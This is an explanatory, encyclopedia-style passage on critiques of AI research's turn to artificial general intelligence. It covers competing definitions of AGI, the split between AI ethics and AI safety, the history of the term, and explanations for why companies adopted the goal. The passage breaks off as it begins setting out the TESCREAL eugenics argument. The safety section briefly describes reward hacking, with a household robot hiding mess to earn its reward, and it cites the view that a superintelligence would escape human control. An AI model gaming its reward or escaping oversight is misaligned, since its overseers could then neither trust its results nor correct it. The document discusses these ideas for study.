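# Critiques of AI research's turn to artificial general intelligence, and the dispute with AI ethics over present harms

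## What AGI, AI ethics and AI safety mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Since the 2010s, the largest AI companies have made building AGI their stated goal. Over the same period, researchers and executives have warned that AGI, or a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task), could wipe out humanity. Critics dispute both the goal and the emphasis on extinction. They say nobody has defined the goal properly, that it serves those who fund it, and that it draws money and attention from harms already under way. Many of these critics work in AI ethics, the research community that studies how AI systems harm people and groups, including on issues of discrimination, privacy, labour and accountability. Much of the response comes from AI safety, the research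 community that studies how to keep highly capable AI systems from causing severe harm through misuse, misaligned aims or loss of control.

### Definitions of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and credits Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with spreading it among computer scientists in the early 2000s. The paper compares nine definitions of AGI or a closely related concept. One requires a machine to fool a human questioner, another requires it to be conscious, and a third requires it to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Four definitions in current use are less unusual but still differ widely.

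OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues approve of this definition's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works. They object that some kinds of intelligence have no clear economic value, and that legal or social barriers may prevent a system from doing a job it is able to do. OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's principles in April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define AGI.

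Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold for AGI with a scale. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. On most cognitive tasks, a "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and an "Expert" one at least the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the top two levels as the 99th percentile and performance above every human. The rating includes the ability to learn new skills but excludes physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent" fits most older definitions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter better matches the 99th percentile level.

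A third approach borrows from intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls a system AGI if it has the range and depth of abilities of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight ten abilities equally, at 10% of the total each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories. A system that scored zero on that ability and full marks on the other nine would reach 90% and fall short of AGI, even if it ran much of the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they set out to measure human-level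 AI, not "economy-level" AI.

The fourth definition comes from ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. Under this definition, how much experience a system needs to learn something new matters far more than what it already knows.

| Definition | What counts | Standard | Reported result |
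|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Economically valuable work, done autonomously | Better than humans at most of it | No agreed test |
| Morris and colleagues | Non-physical tasks, including learning | Median skilled adult on most tasks, for "Competent" | Chatbots of 2023: "Emerging" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities from human intelligence tests | 100% | GPT-4: 27%; GPT-5: 57% |
| ARC Prize | Learning new skills | Any human skill, at human efficiency | GPT-6 Astra: human efficiency on one test |

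Whether GPT-4 counts as AGI depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that GPT-4 and its rivals already were AGIs, because generality is what matters and the models could discuss or attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues put the same generation of models on the lowest level of their scale because the models' answers were too unreliable. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 got barely a quarter of the way to AGI.

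Far stronger models have not settled what AGI means. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the model met the bar for AGI. The Hindustan Times reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch. ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC Prize test, places a system in small game-like worlds without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, where it could carry forward only written notes. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed people on this measure but does not call it AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

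The same family of models looks weaker on paid work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Astra and other models the regular tasks of their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Astra averaged 65% on the marking scheme. Its successor, GPT-6.2, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. Yet in the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. One small employer is too small a sample of "most economically valuable work" to settle whether OpenAI has met its own definition, but the result counts against the idea that a perfect score for learning amounts to the ability to do a job. The gap may not last. In *A Significant Increase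 in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports that by July 2026 the best AI agent could complete 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% when the centre released the test in October 2025.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the disagreement over what AGI means comes from the nature of the term, not only from the youth of the field. He compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept: a term, like "art" or "democracy", that both describes and praises a thing, so that competent users go on disagreeing even when they agree on the facts. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and it succeeded under only one, which looks at task performance. He did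 the scoring alone, so the exercise is best read as an illustration. The dispute over Astra fits his account, because hardly anyone disputes the scores. Still, a system that met all four thresholds in the table would leave much less to argue about, and the more recent proposals have become more alike. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's sequel to the levels, also starts from a list of human cognitive abilities.

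### Two research communities

AI ethics and AI safety have older roots in the ethics of technology, science and technology studies, and safety engineering. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates their present form from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems into everyday use.

AI ethics grew out of research on the social effects of algorithms. It grew faster once deployed systems began to cause documented harm, for example by treating people differently according to race or sex. The field has two annual conferences, both dating from 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counts 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers published by July 2025. AI safety has no peer-reviewed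 conference devoted to it alone, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. To assemble a comparable set of safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to search the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

AI safety began with an argument about machines that did not yet exist. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered AGI an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential or its control over its future. Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that people must work on its aims before building it. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone, so he opposes the race to build it.

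In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned these worries into an engineering agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It names five problems, which a household robot can illustrate:

- negative side effects: the robot breaks a vase because nobody told it that vases matter;
- reward hacking: it earns its reward for a clean room by hiding the mess;
- scalable oversight: its owner cannot check every action, and has to judge the whole from a few;
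- safe exploration: it has to try new things without trying a wet mop on an electrical socket;
- distributional shift: it learned its job in a home and now has to work in a factory.

None of the five problems requires a superintelligence, which helped bring machine-learning researchers into the field. But Roytburg and Miller point out that the problems closely follow the older fears. Side effects recall Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine told only to make paperclips turns the world into them, and scalable oversight is a small version of supervising something more intelligent than oneself. The field also drew money and ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

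Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics can interpret the same failure differently. Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, and the program marks down women. A safety researcher would tend to call this a badly specified objective, because the designers wanted good employees and the program learned to imitate old choices. An ethics researcher would say the program has reproduced past unfairness on a larger scale, and would also object to the company's decision to use it and to applicants having no way to appeal. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between control and justice. Safety researchers ask how to make a system keep to its objective, while ethics researchers ask whose objective it is. The two communities therefore differ in what they count as a harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics papers focus on injustice and tangible harm, while AI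 safety papers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

AI ethics and AI safety also differ in the evidence they use. Harms that have already happened leave victims and records, and AI ethics has a stronger tradition of interviews, fieldwork and projects run with the people affected. Safety researchers cannot interview people harmed by machines that do not exist yet, so they rely more on theoretical argument, standard tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into behaving badly. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both communities and interviewed 17. Nearly all the groups wanted more evidence about AI's effects on people, but technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than others did. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". The survey bears only indirectly on the divide between ethics and safety,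 because Bo and colleagues sorted people by discipline and technical work is not the same as safety work.

Safety researchers propose better training objectives, limits on what a system can do unsupervised, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Ethics researchers favour regulation, legal liability, and giving affected people a say in a system's design and in whether anyone should build it. Each side finds the other's remedies inadequate. An engineer may not know how to write "justice" into a training procedure, and a critic may answer that a perfectly obedient system does not protect the people its owner wants to harm. The remedies still overlap, since interpretability and the demand for transparent decisions both start from the fact that nobody can see why a model did what it did.

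Other scholars study the researchers themselves. Critical AI studies is humanities and social-science work that examines the power, history and assumptions behind AI. It draws on the sociology of science, which studies how groups of scientists come to agree on what counts as knowledge. One theme is measurement. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that tests of AI help to make a model appear to be a certain kind of thing, and that a test which treats the model as an isolated predictor hides the people and institutions that give its output meaning. Johnson's approach is sociotechnical, meaning that it treats a system's effects as the product of both the technology and the people and institutions that build and use it. Another theme is what sociologists call boundary work, a community's efforts to decide who belongs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see it in arguments over who does "real"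 safety or "serious" ethics, and over which problems deserve funding. Such work can explain why a research community holds a belief, but neither that explanation nor the source of the community's funding settles whether the belief is true.

### Near-term and long-term

The dispute is often described as one between near-term and long-term concerns, which mixes four distinctions: when a harm occurs, how certain it is, how severe it is, and whether it is caused by a system's capability or its use. Roytburg and Miller, for example, summarise the critics' complaint as a contrast between low-probability, high-impact existential risks and immediate, realised harms. The two sides of that contrast differ in probability, severity and timing, which need not go together.

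A program that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits does certain and immediate harm. The harm can be severe, and its effects may last for decades if the family loses its home. Even a simple program can do this, because the fault lies in how an office uses it. Other present dangers come from capability, the usual subject of "long-term" concern. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" under its frontier safety framework, the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The rating means that Astra can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself, as Business Standard reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. How much damage follows is uncertain and depends partly on who gets access. Altman gives a case with far higher stakes, in which a model makes it easier to create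 a new pathogen. That harm would require both a capable system and a person willing to misuse it. Some harms are slow but not speculative, such as the loss of skills that Bo and colleagues list among people who hand their thinking to a machine.

Separating the four also shows what people disagree about. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years can fear extinction for the sake of people now alive, without accepting longtermism. A critic who thinks the scenario far-fetched disagrees with that person about probability, so arguments about the moral weight of future generations will not settle their dispute. Two people who agree on the probability may still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a smaller loss that is certain.

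Three questions underlie the wider dispute: why AGI became the goal of so much AI research, whether it is a good goal, and whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harm.

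## How AGI became a stated goal of AI research

The ambition to build a generally intelligent machine is as old as the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which sought money for a summer workshop. Ten people would spend two months on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They would look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems that summer.

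"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) said that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the machines available. Sixty-five years later, companies that wanted to build AGI made nearly the opposite bet, that fairly simple training methods would produce general intelligence with enough computing power.

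### The retreat to narrow tasks

Researchers soon turned to smaller problems, partly because of their equipment. *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Brooks, 2018) describes how a researcher in the early 1960s got an image into a computer by printing a photograph, fixing it to a rotating drum and measuring the brightness of one spot at a time. Work on games, logic and algebra needed no cameras or robot arms. Much other early work took place in the "blocks world", a simulated scene of toy blocks that a program had to recognise, describe or stack. According to Brooks, a roboticist, people worked on toy blocks only because they hoped to make progress on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence.

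As results accumulated, nobody could keep up with the whole of AI, and researchers split into at least twenty or thirty specialised groups, many with their own journals and conferences. Some narrow programs also proved useful in themselves. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described a major shift from general problem-solvers to "performance programs", each highly competent in one area. Nilsson thought the field was about to turn back towards general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, as people do. The turn took longer than he expected, but today's AI agents do use calculators, search engines and other software this way.

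### The term and the first AGI companies

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is mainly about machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Gubrud warned that such machines, combined with AI that could replace people at any stage of industry or warfare, might let a country build a vast arsenal in about a day. A country that started one copying cycle after its enemy would face forces twice the size of its own, so every country would feel pressure to start first.

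Goertzel did not know of this paper when he needed a similar phrase five years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm, objecting that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is. He still preferred the term to "strong AI", because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built very good chess programs.

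Only a small minority of researchers worked under the new label. Brooks counted 47 papers in the first ten years of the AGI community's journal, and about 20 a year at its conference. By comparison, one computer vision journal had published 2,080 articles since 1987.

In 2010 Legg took the goal into business by founding DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. At a talk beside San Francisco Bay that August, Hassabis began to tell the audience what he was trying to build but hesitated before saying "AGI", according to an article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory and referred to "human-level AI" in their announcement.

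OpenAI put AGI at the centre of its mission in its 2018 charter. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, dates the term's entry into the mainstream to the charter, because OpenAI made it respectable among companies, investors and journalists. OpenAI was also concerned that the late stages of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project with compatible values that came close to AGI first.

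### From scaling to superintelligence

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the model's size, its training data or the computing power spent on training. For size, the curve was roughly

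L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values that a model adjusts as it learns) and N_c is a constant. A model ten times larger therefore has about 0.84 times the loss, a reduction of 16%, as long as it has enough data and training. That is a modest gain for a much larger model, but a predictable one, so a company could estimate the result before paying for it. Loss is not the same thing as intelligence, however, and the formula does not tell anyone which new abilities a lower loss will bring.

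Much of the industry nonetheless came to treat scaling as the route to AGI. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) describes the dominant approach as training ever larger general-purpose models on text from across the internet, in the belief that human-level reasoning in every field will eventually follow.

Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there was broad agreement that AGI was a theoretical benchmark, according to *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia-style article. Afterwards people began to argue about whether AI had already reached it. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Altman wrote in September 2024 of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. By December 2025 Altman was saying that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and he proposed that the field define superintelligence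 instead.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have also begun to plan for what comes after AGI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They consider four ways to get there from AGI: more scaling, a new kind of AI, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. They do not claim to know how fast any of these would be. Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, co-wrote the paper.

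### A return or a refocusing?

Brooks gives the strongest testimony that the goal was not new. In 2018 he wrote, "General intelligence has always been the goal", and complained that the name "AGI" had misled journalists into thinking that a push for human-level AI had only just begun. The Dartmouth proposal supports him, and even lists self-improvement, the last of the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues discuss.

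But Brooks was describing what attracted people to the field, and his claim that all AI researchers ultimately wanted human-level intelligence is too broad. Nilsson's performance programs had value whether or not they led to general intelligence. A researcher could spend a career on computer vision and get cameras to recognise faces without ever making a decision that depended on a plan for AGI.

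Brooks also mistakenly concluded from this history that there was no reason to expect a sudden change, since thousands of researchers had already worked on the problem for 62 years. To check, he looked at two groups that journalists often cited, a Californian institute working on the mathematics of safe AGI and a company in Eastern Europe, but the advances came from elsewhere. Two years after his essay, the scaling results gave companies a method they could pay for.

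In 1955, general machine intelligence was a conjecture to investigate over a summer, but when the ambition returned, organisations adopted it as a goal. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past decade AGI has gone from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. They work for one of those organisations, but their description fits the record. Hassabis hesitated to name the goal in 2010, and by 2018 OpenAI had announced it in a charter. Scattered academic groups once pursued general intelligence through many separate problems, whereas a few companies now pursue it mainly through one kind of model.

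The measure of success also shifted. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at paid work, which a company could achieve without understanding intelligence. The goal therefore predates the technology companies that some critics say invented it, though these critics are right that the companies changed what counts as reaching it.

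Accounts of why AI companies adopted AGI as a goal usually cite technical success, capital, industry's control of computing power and researchers, or rivalry between states. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres add an ideological explanation, tracing the goal to movements with roots in eugenics.

### Technical success

The companies explain the goal by saying that general-purpose AI started to work. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that few people would have predicted when OpenAI wrote its charter. AI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also found nearly a thousand security weaknesses in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted repairs. The same general approach produced results in mathematics, software and security, as one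 would expect if general intelligence were a sensible goal.

This explains why so many people came to take the goal seriously after 2020, but not why DeepMind's founders chose it in 2010 or OpenAI's in 2015, before the method existed. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, which may have encouraged OpenAI's founders, but Hassabis and Legg had already started DeepMind by then.

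Success with general models also does not require a company to make AGI its goal. A company could improve them indefinitely and sell them as tools. Belova and colleagues want the industry to build groups of small specialist models instead, with one model passing each question to the right specialists. They argue that large language models reason deeply only in fields that already have precise rules and concepts, such as mathematics and programming. Whether or not they are right about that, their proposal shows that companies can still choose what to build as the technology improves.

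### Capital

Training the largest models costs so much that a developer must promise a very large return. A machine that could do most paid work is one of the few products big enough to justify the cost. Belsunces Gonçalves gives dated figures for two deals that he links to AGI:

- In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, with AGI among its objectives.
- In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion from investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion and was the largest single funding round that a private technology start-up had ever held.

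Money also helped to produce the technical success. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips have given about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, while investment in hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year. Together these make about 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth in computing power that they report for the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms add a further factor of about 3. Multiplying all three gives

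1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If investment stopped growing, the same figures would give only 4.5-fold growth. On these estimates higher spending has contributed more to the growth of raw computing power than better chips have. Technical success and capital are therefore hard to separate: results attracted money, and the money bought further results.

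Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the vagueness of AGI helps companies raise money. Nobody has settled what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive or how it will make money. Each investor can therefore fill the gaps with different hopes, and a company that misses one target can point to another. He calls the hype around AGI "deep" because its promises are so large and distant that hardly anyone can check them now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, surrounds a particular product and fades if the product disappoints.

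The argument plausibly explains how the promise attracts investors, but it overstates how hard the promise is to check. Belsunces Gonçalves himself cites forecasts with dates. Legg estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. People can also test the systems that companies release along the way, and the results listed by Genewein and colleagues are more than promises. Some of the history in *Deep Hype* is also unreliable. Belsunces Gonçalves credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining "AGI", which Goertzel denies, and he places a March 2023 open letter after a Senate hearing held that May.

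The order of events also counts against the capital explanation. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to work without needing to make a financial return, and it created a for-profit arm only in 2019, after publishing its charter. Investors allowed OpenAI to pursue its existing goal on a far larger scale, and once they had put in tens of billions of dollars, the company would have found that goal much harder to give up.

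The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how money affected what counted as AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, explain that under the agreement Microsoft would stop benefiting from OpenAI's work once that work amounted to AGI. According to leaked documents, the threshold was $100 billion in profits. So Microsoft had a reason to want AGI declared late, while OpenAI had a reason to want it declared early. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that a threshold of this kind may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

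The clause also complicates the idea that investors were paying for AGI. Taken literally, it denied AGI to Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor. Microsoft was presumably paying for the products that would come before AGI, and many products could fall short of the threshold.

### Industry's hold on computing power and researchers

A few companies control many of the resources that large-scale AI research needs. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that the share of new AI PhDs going to work in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Its presence in published research grew more slowly. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

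Whittaker (2021), in *The steep cost of capture*, argues that this concentration helped determine which kind of AI succeeded. The neural-network methods behind the breakthroughs of the early 2010s were decades old, but the supply of data and computing power had changed, and large technology companies had more of both than anyone else. She argues that an approach that depends on scale makes researchers depend on those companies, and that academics who need the companies' resources are less free to criticise them or try something different. Belova and colleagues similarly say that cost limits AI development to a few well-funded bodies.

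Funding can create the same dependence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked for the funding sources of AI faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding it could trace had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared the companies' behaviour to the tobacco industry's support for friendly research. The comparison identifies a conflict of interest, but the figure does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Some of these academics may have held the same views beforehand.

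Control of resources explains well why a company's choice of goal could become the direction of a whole field. A student who wants to work on the most capable models has few places to go, most of which are trying to build AGI. Control of resources explains less well why the companies chose AGI. In the early 2010s, large technology companies used their data and computing power mainly for narrow purposes such as search, advertising and speech recognition, and could have continued to do so. Ahmed and colleagues count employees, papers and models, but these counts do not measure researchers' goals. If Brooks is right about what drew people into AI, many researchers did not need a company to persuade them to pursue AGI.

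### Rivalry between states

Fear of falling behind another country gives even people who would rather nobody built AGI a reason to build it. Gubrud made this argument before any company existed to pursue AGI. A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to move first, and each side's preparations confirm the other's fears.

By 2025 this had become a common argument in Washington. Belsunces Gonçalves cites analysts at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, who compare AGI to nuclear technology. He also cites Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that technology companies backed and President Trump endorsed. Its supporters justified the expense partly as a way to stay ahead in an AI race. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* recommends that democracies form an "entente" to gain a clear lead over their rivals in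 powerful AI.

Rivalry between states cannot explain why the AGI companies were founded, though. DeepMind's founders were private individuals in London, and the race that OpenAI worried about in 2018 was between developers. Governments became heavily involved only after the technology began to look powerful, and even Stargate was to be funded mainly by private money.

The argument from rivalry also benefits the companies that make it. A company that describes AGI as a weapon that a hostile country will otherwise build first can present its requests for electricity, chips or light regulation as a matter of national security. The rivalry can still be real. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing AGI will transform society is enough to create the pressure, because people who believe this will compete to have AGI first, and their competition makes its arrival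 more likely. Rivalry therefore explains why companies find it hard to stop better than it explains why they began.

### How company leaders write about AGI

Several scholars have looked for the reasons behind the goal in what company leaders publish. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He treats them as attempts to establish a "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the sociology of science for a shared, publicly performed vision of the future that science and technology could bring about. The essays differ greatly in style. Altman's is about a thousand words long and has the tone of a prophecy, while Amodei's is ten times as long and reads more like a scientific estimate. Barkett nevertheless finds the same four moves in both:

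- The writer distances himself from hype before making very large predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then foresees a doubling of the human lifespan.
- He presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman takes the reader from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age".
- He admits to risks, then quickly returns to the benefits. Altman gives the loss of jobs one paragraph and compares worried readers to lamplighters who could not imagine modern prosperity.
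- He makes his own company seem necessary without mentioning its business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett's best evidence for the second move is Altman's summary of how AI reached this point: "deep learning worked". The phrase leaves out the people who chose to fund this approach over others and the money they spent, which makes a series of decisions sound like a fact of nature. Altman wrote in much the same way in 2021, before ChatGPT. Fisher and Severini note that he called the coming technological change "unstoppable".

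The reading is less convincing elsewhere. Altman also writes that the path ahead is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and something that depends on human will is not inevitable. Barkett finds inevitability in Amodei's essay too, but the passage is about the spread of democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei qualifies it: "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett's treatment of risk also has a weakness. If ignoring the dangers promotes AGI, and discussing them makes the promotion more credible, it is hard to see what a leader could write that would count against the theory. Barkett does offer a test, whether an admission of doubt narrows the later claims, and he judges that Amodei's does not.

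Barkett argues that two competing companies with different cultures would not write so similarly unless their shared position led them to. He accepts that imitation or shared commercial interests may explain part of the similarity. Two essays of the same kind, published within weeks of each other, are too few to tell these explanations apart. Comparing them with essays by leaders in a different position, such as university scientists or the heads of companies that build only specialised AI, would show whether the four moves are specific to AGI companies or common in optimistic writing about technology.

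Fisher and Severini examine what a wider range of writers assume about history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and divide each camp in two. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the transformation is certain, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range predictions but expect progress to level off. Strong skeptics think such predictions are worthless or a poor use of attention.

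According to Fisher and Severini, these camps disagree less about machines than about three questions that no experiment can settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress speeds up or flattens out. Their example of the third is a long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve running through the whole history of technology, while Modis sees an S-curve that will level off. The early parts of the two curves look alike, so the same data can support either. Modis's own forecast of internet use, based on an S-curve he fitted in 2005, was too low. He expected use to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

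Fisher and Severini are right that technical expertise alone cannot tell anyone what AI will do to society, but they underestimate how much evidence can settle about what the machines can do. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI which learns from human behaviour would not do better than humans where there is no good information on the desired outcome. His argument allowed for progress in fields with clear right answers, such as mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results give anyone who doubted in January 2025 that AI could ever exceed its human examples a reason to reconsider, regardless of their views on the course of history.

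A close reading can show what a text leaves out, how it presents choices, and whether rival companies use the same language, but not why the author wrote it. A sincere believer in AGI, a chief executive trying to reassure investors, or someone who is both could have written *The Intelligence Age*. Barkett says that he is not accusing either man of bad faith and that he has no evidence of how readers responded. Belsunces Gonçalves is less careful about intent. He observes that uncertainty benefits investors and concludes that company leaders use it strategically, which would need evidence of what they intended.

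Evidence about motive would have to come from private messages, contracts, or decisions that cost a company money. The $100 billion clause is better evidence than any essay because Microsoft and OpenAI did not write it for the public. It shows what the two companies would accept as AGI when their own profits depended on the definition, but not why either wanted to build it.

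## The claim that the AGI goal has eugenic roots

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres argue that AI companies took up AGI under the influence of seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the word TESCREAL. They say these movements grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, the project of improving the human population by controlling who has children. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Torres is a philosopher who spent years among longtermists before turning against them. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists three kinds of source the paper uses: writings by leading figures in the pursuit of AGI, investigative journalism about money and connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

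Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website based on the paper, describes each movement and the link to eugenics that Gebru and Torres allege.

| Movement | Main idea | Leading figures | Alleged link to eugenics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman", with longer lives and greater abilities | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom | Huxley led the British Eugenics Society |
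| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More | Members ranked races by intelligence on a mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a sudden break in human history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel | Goertzel wanted to build "transhuman AGI" |
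| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Preoccupation with IQ |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord | One organisation tried out a score based partly on IQ |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill | Calculations that make present disasters look small |

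### The argument and its evidence

The argument has five steps:
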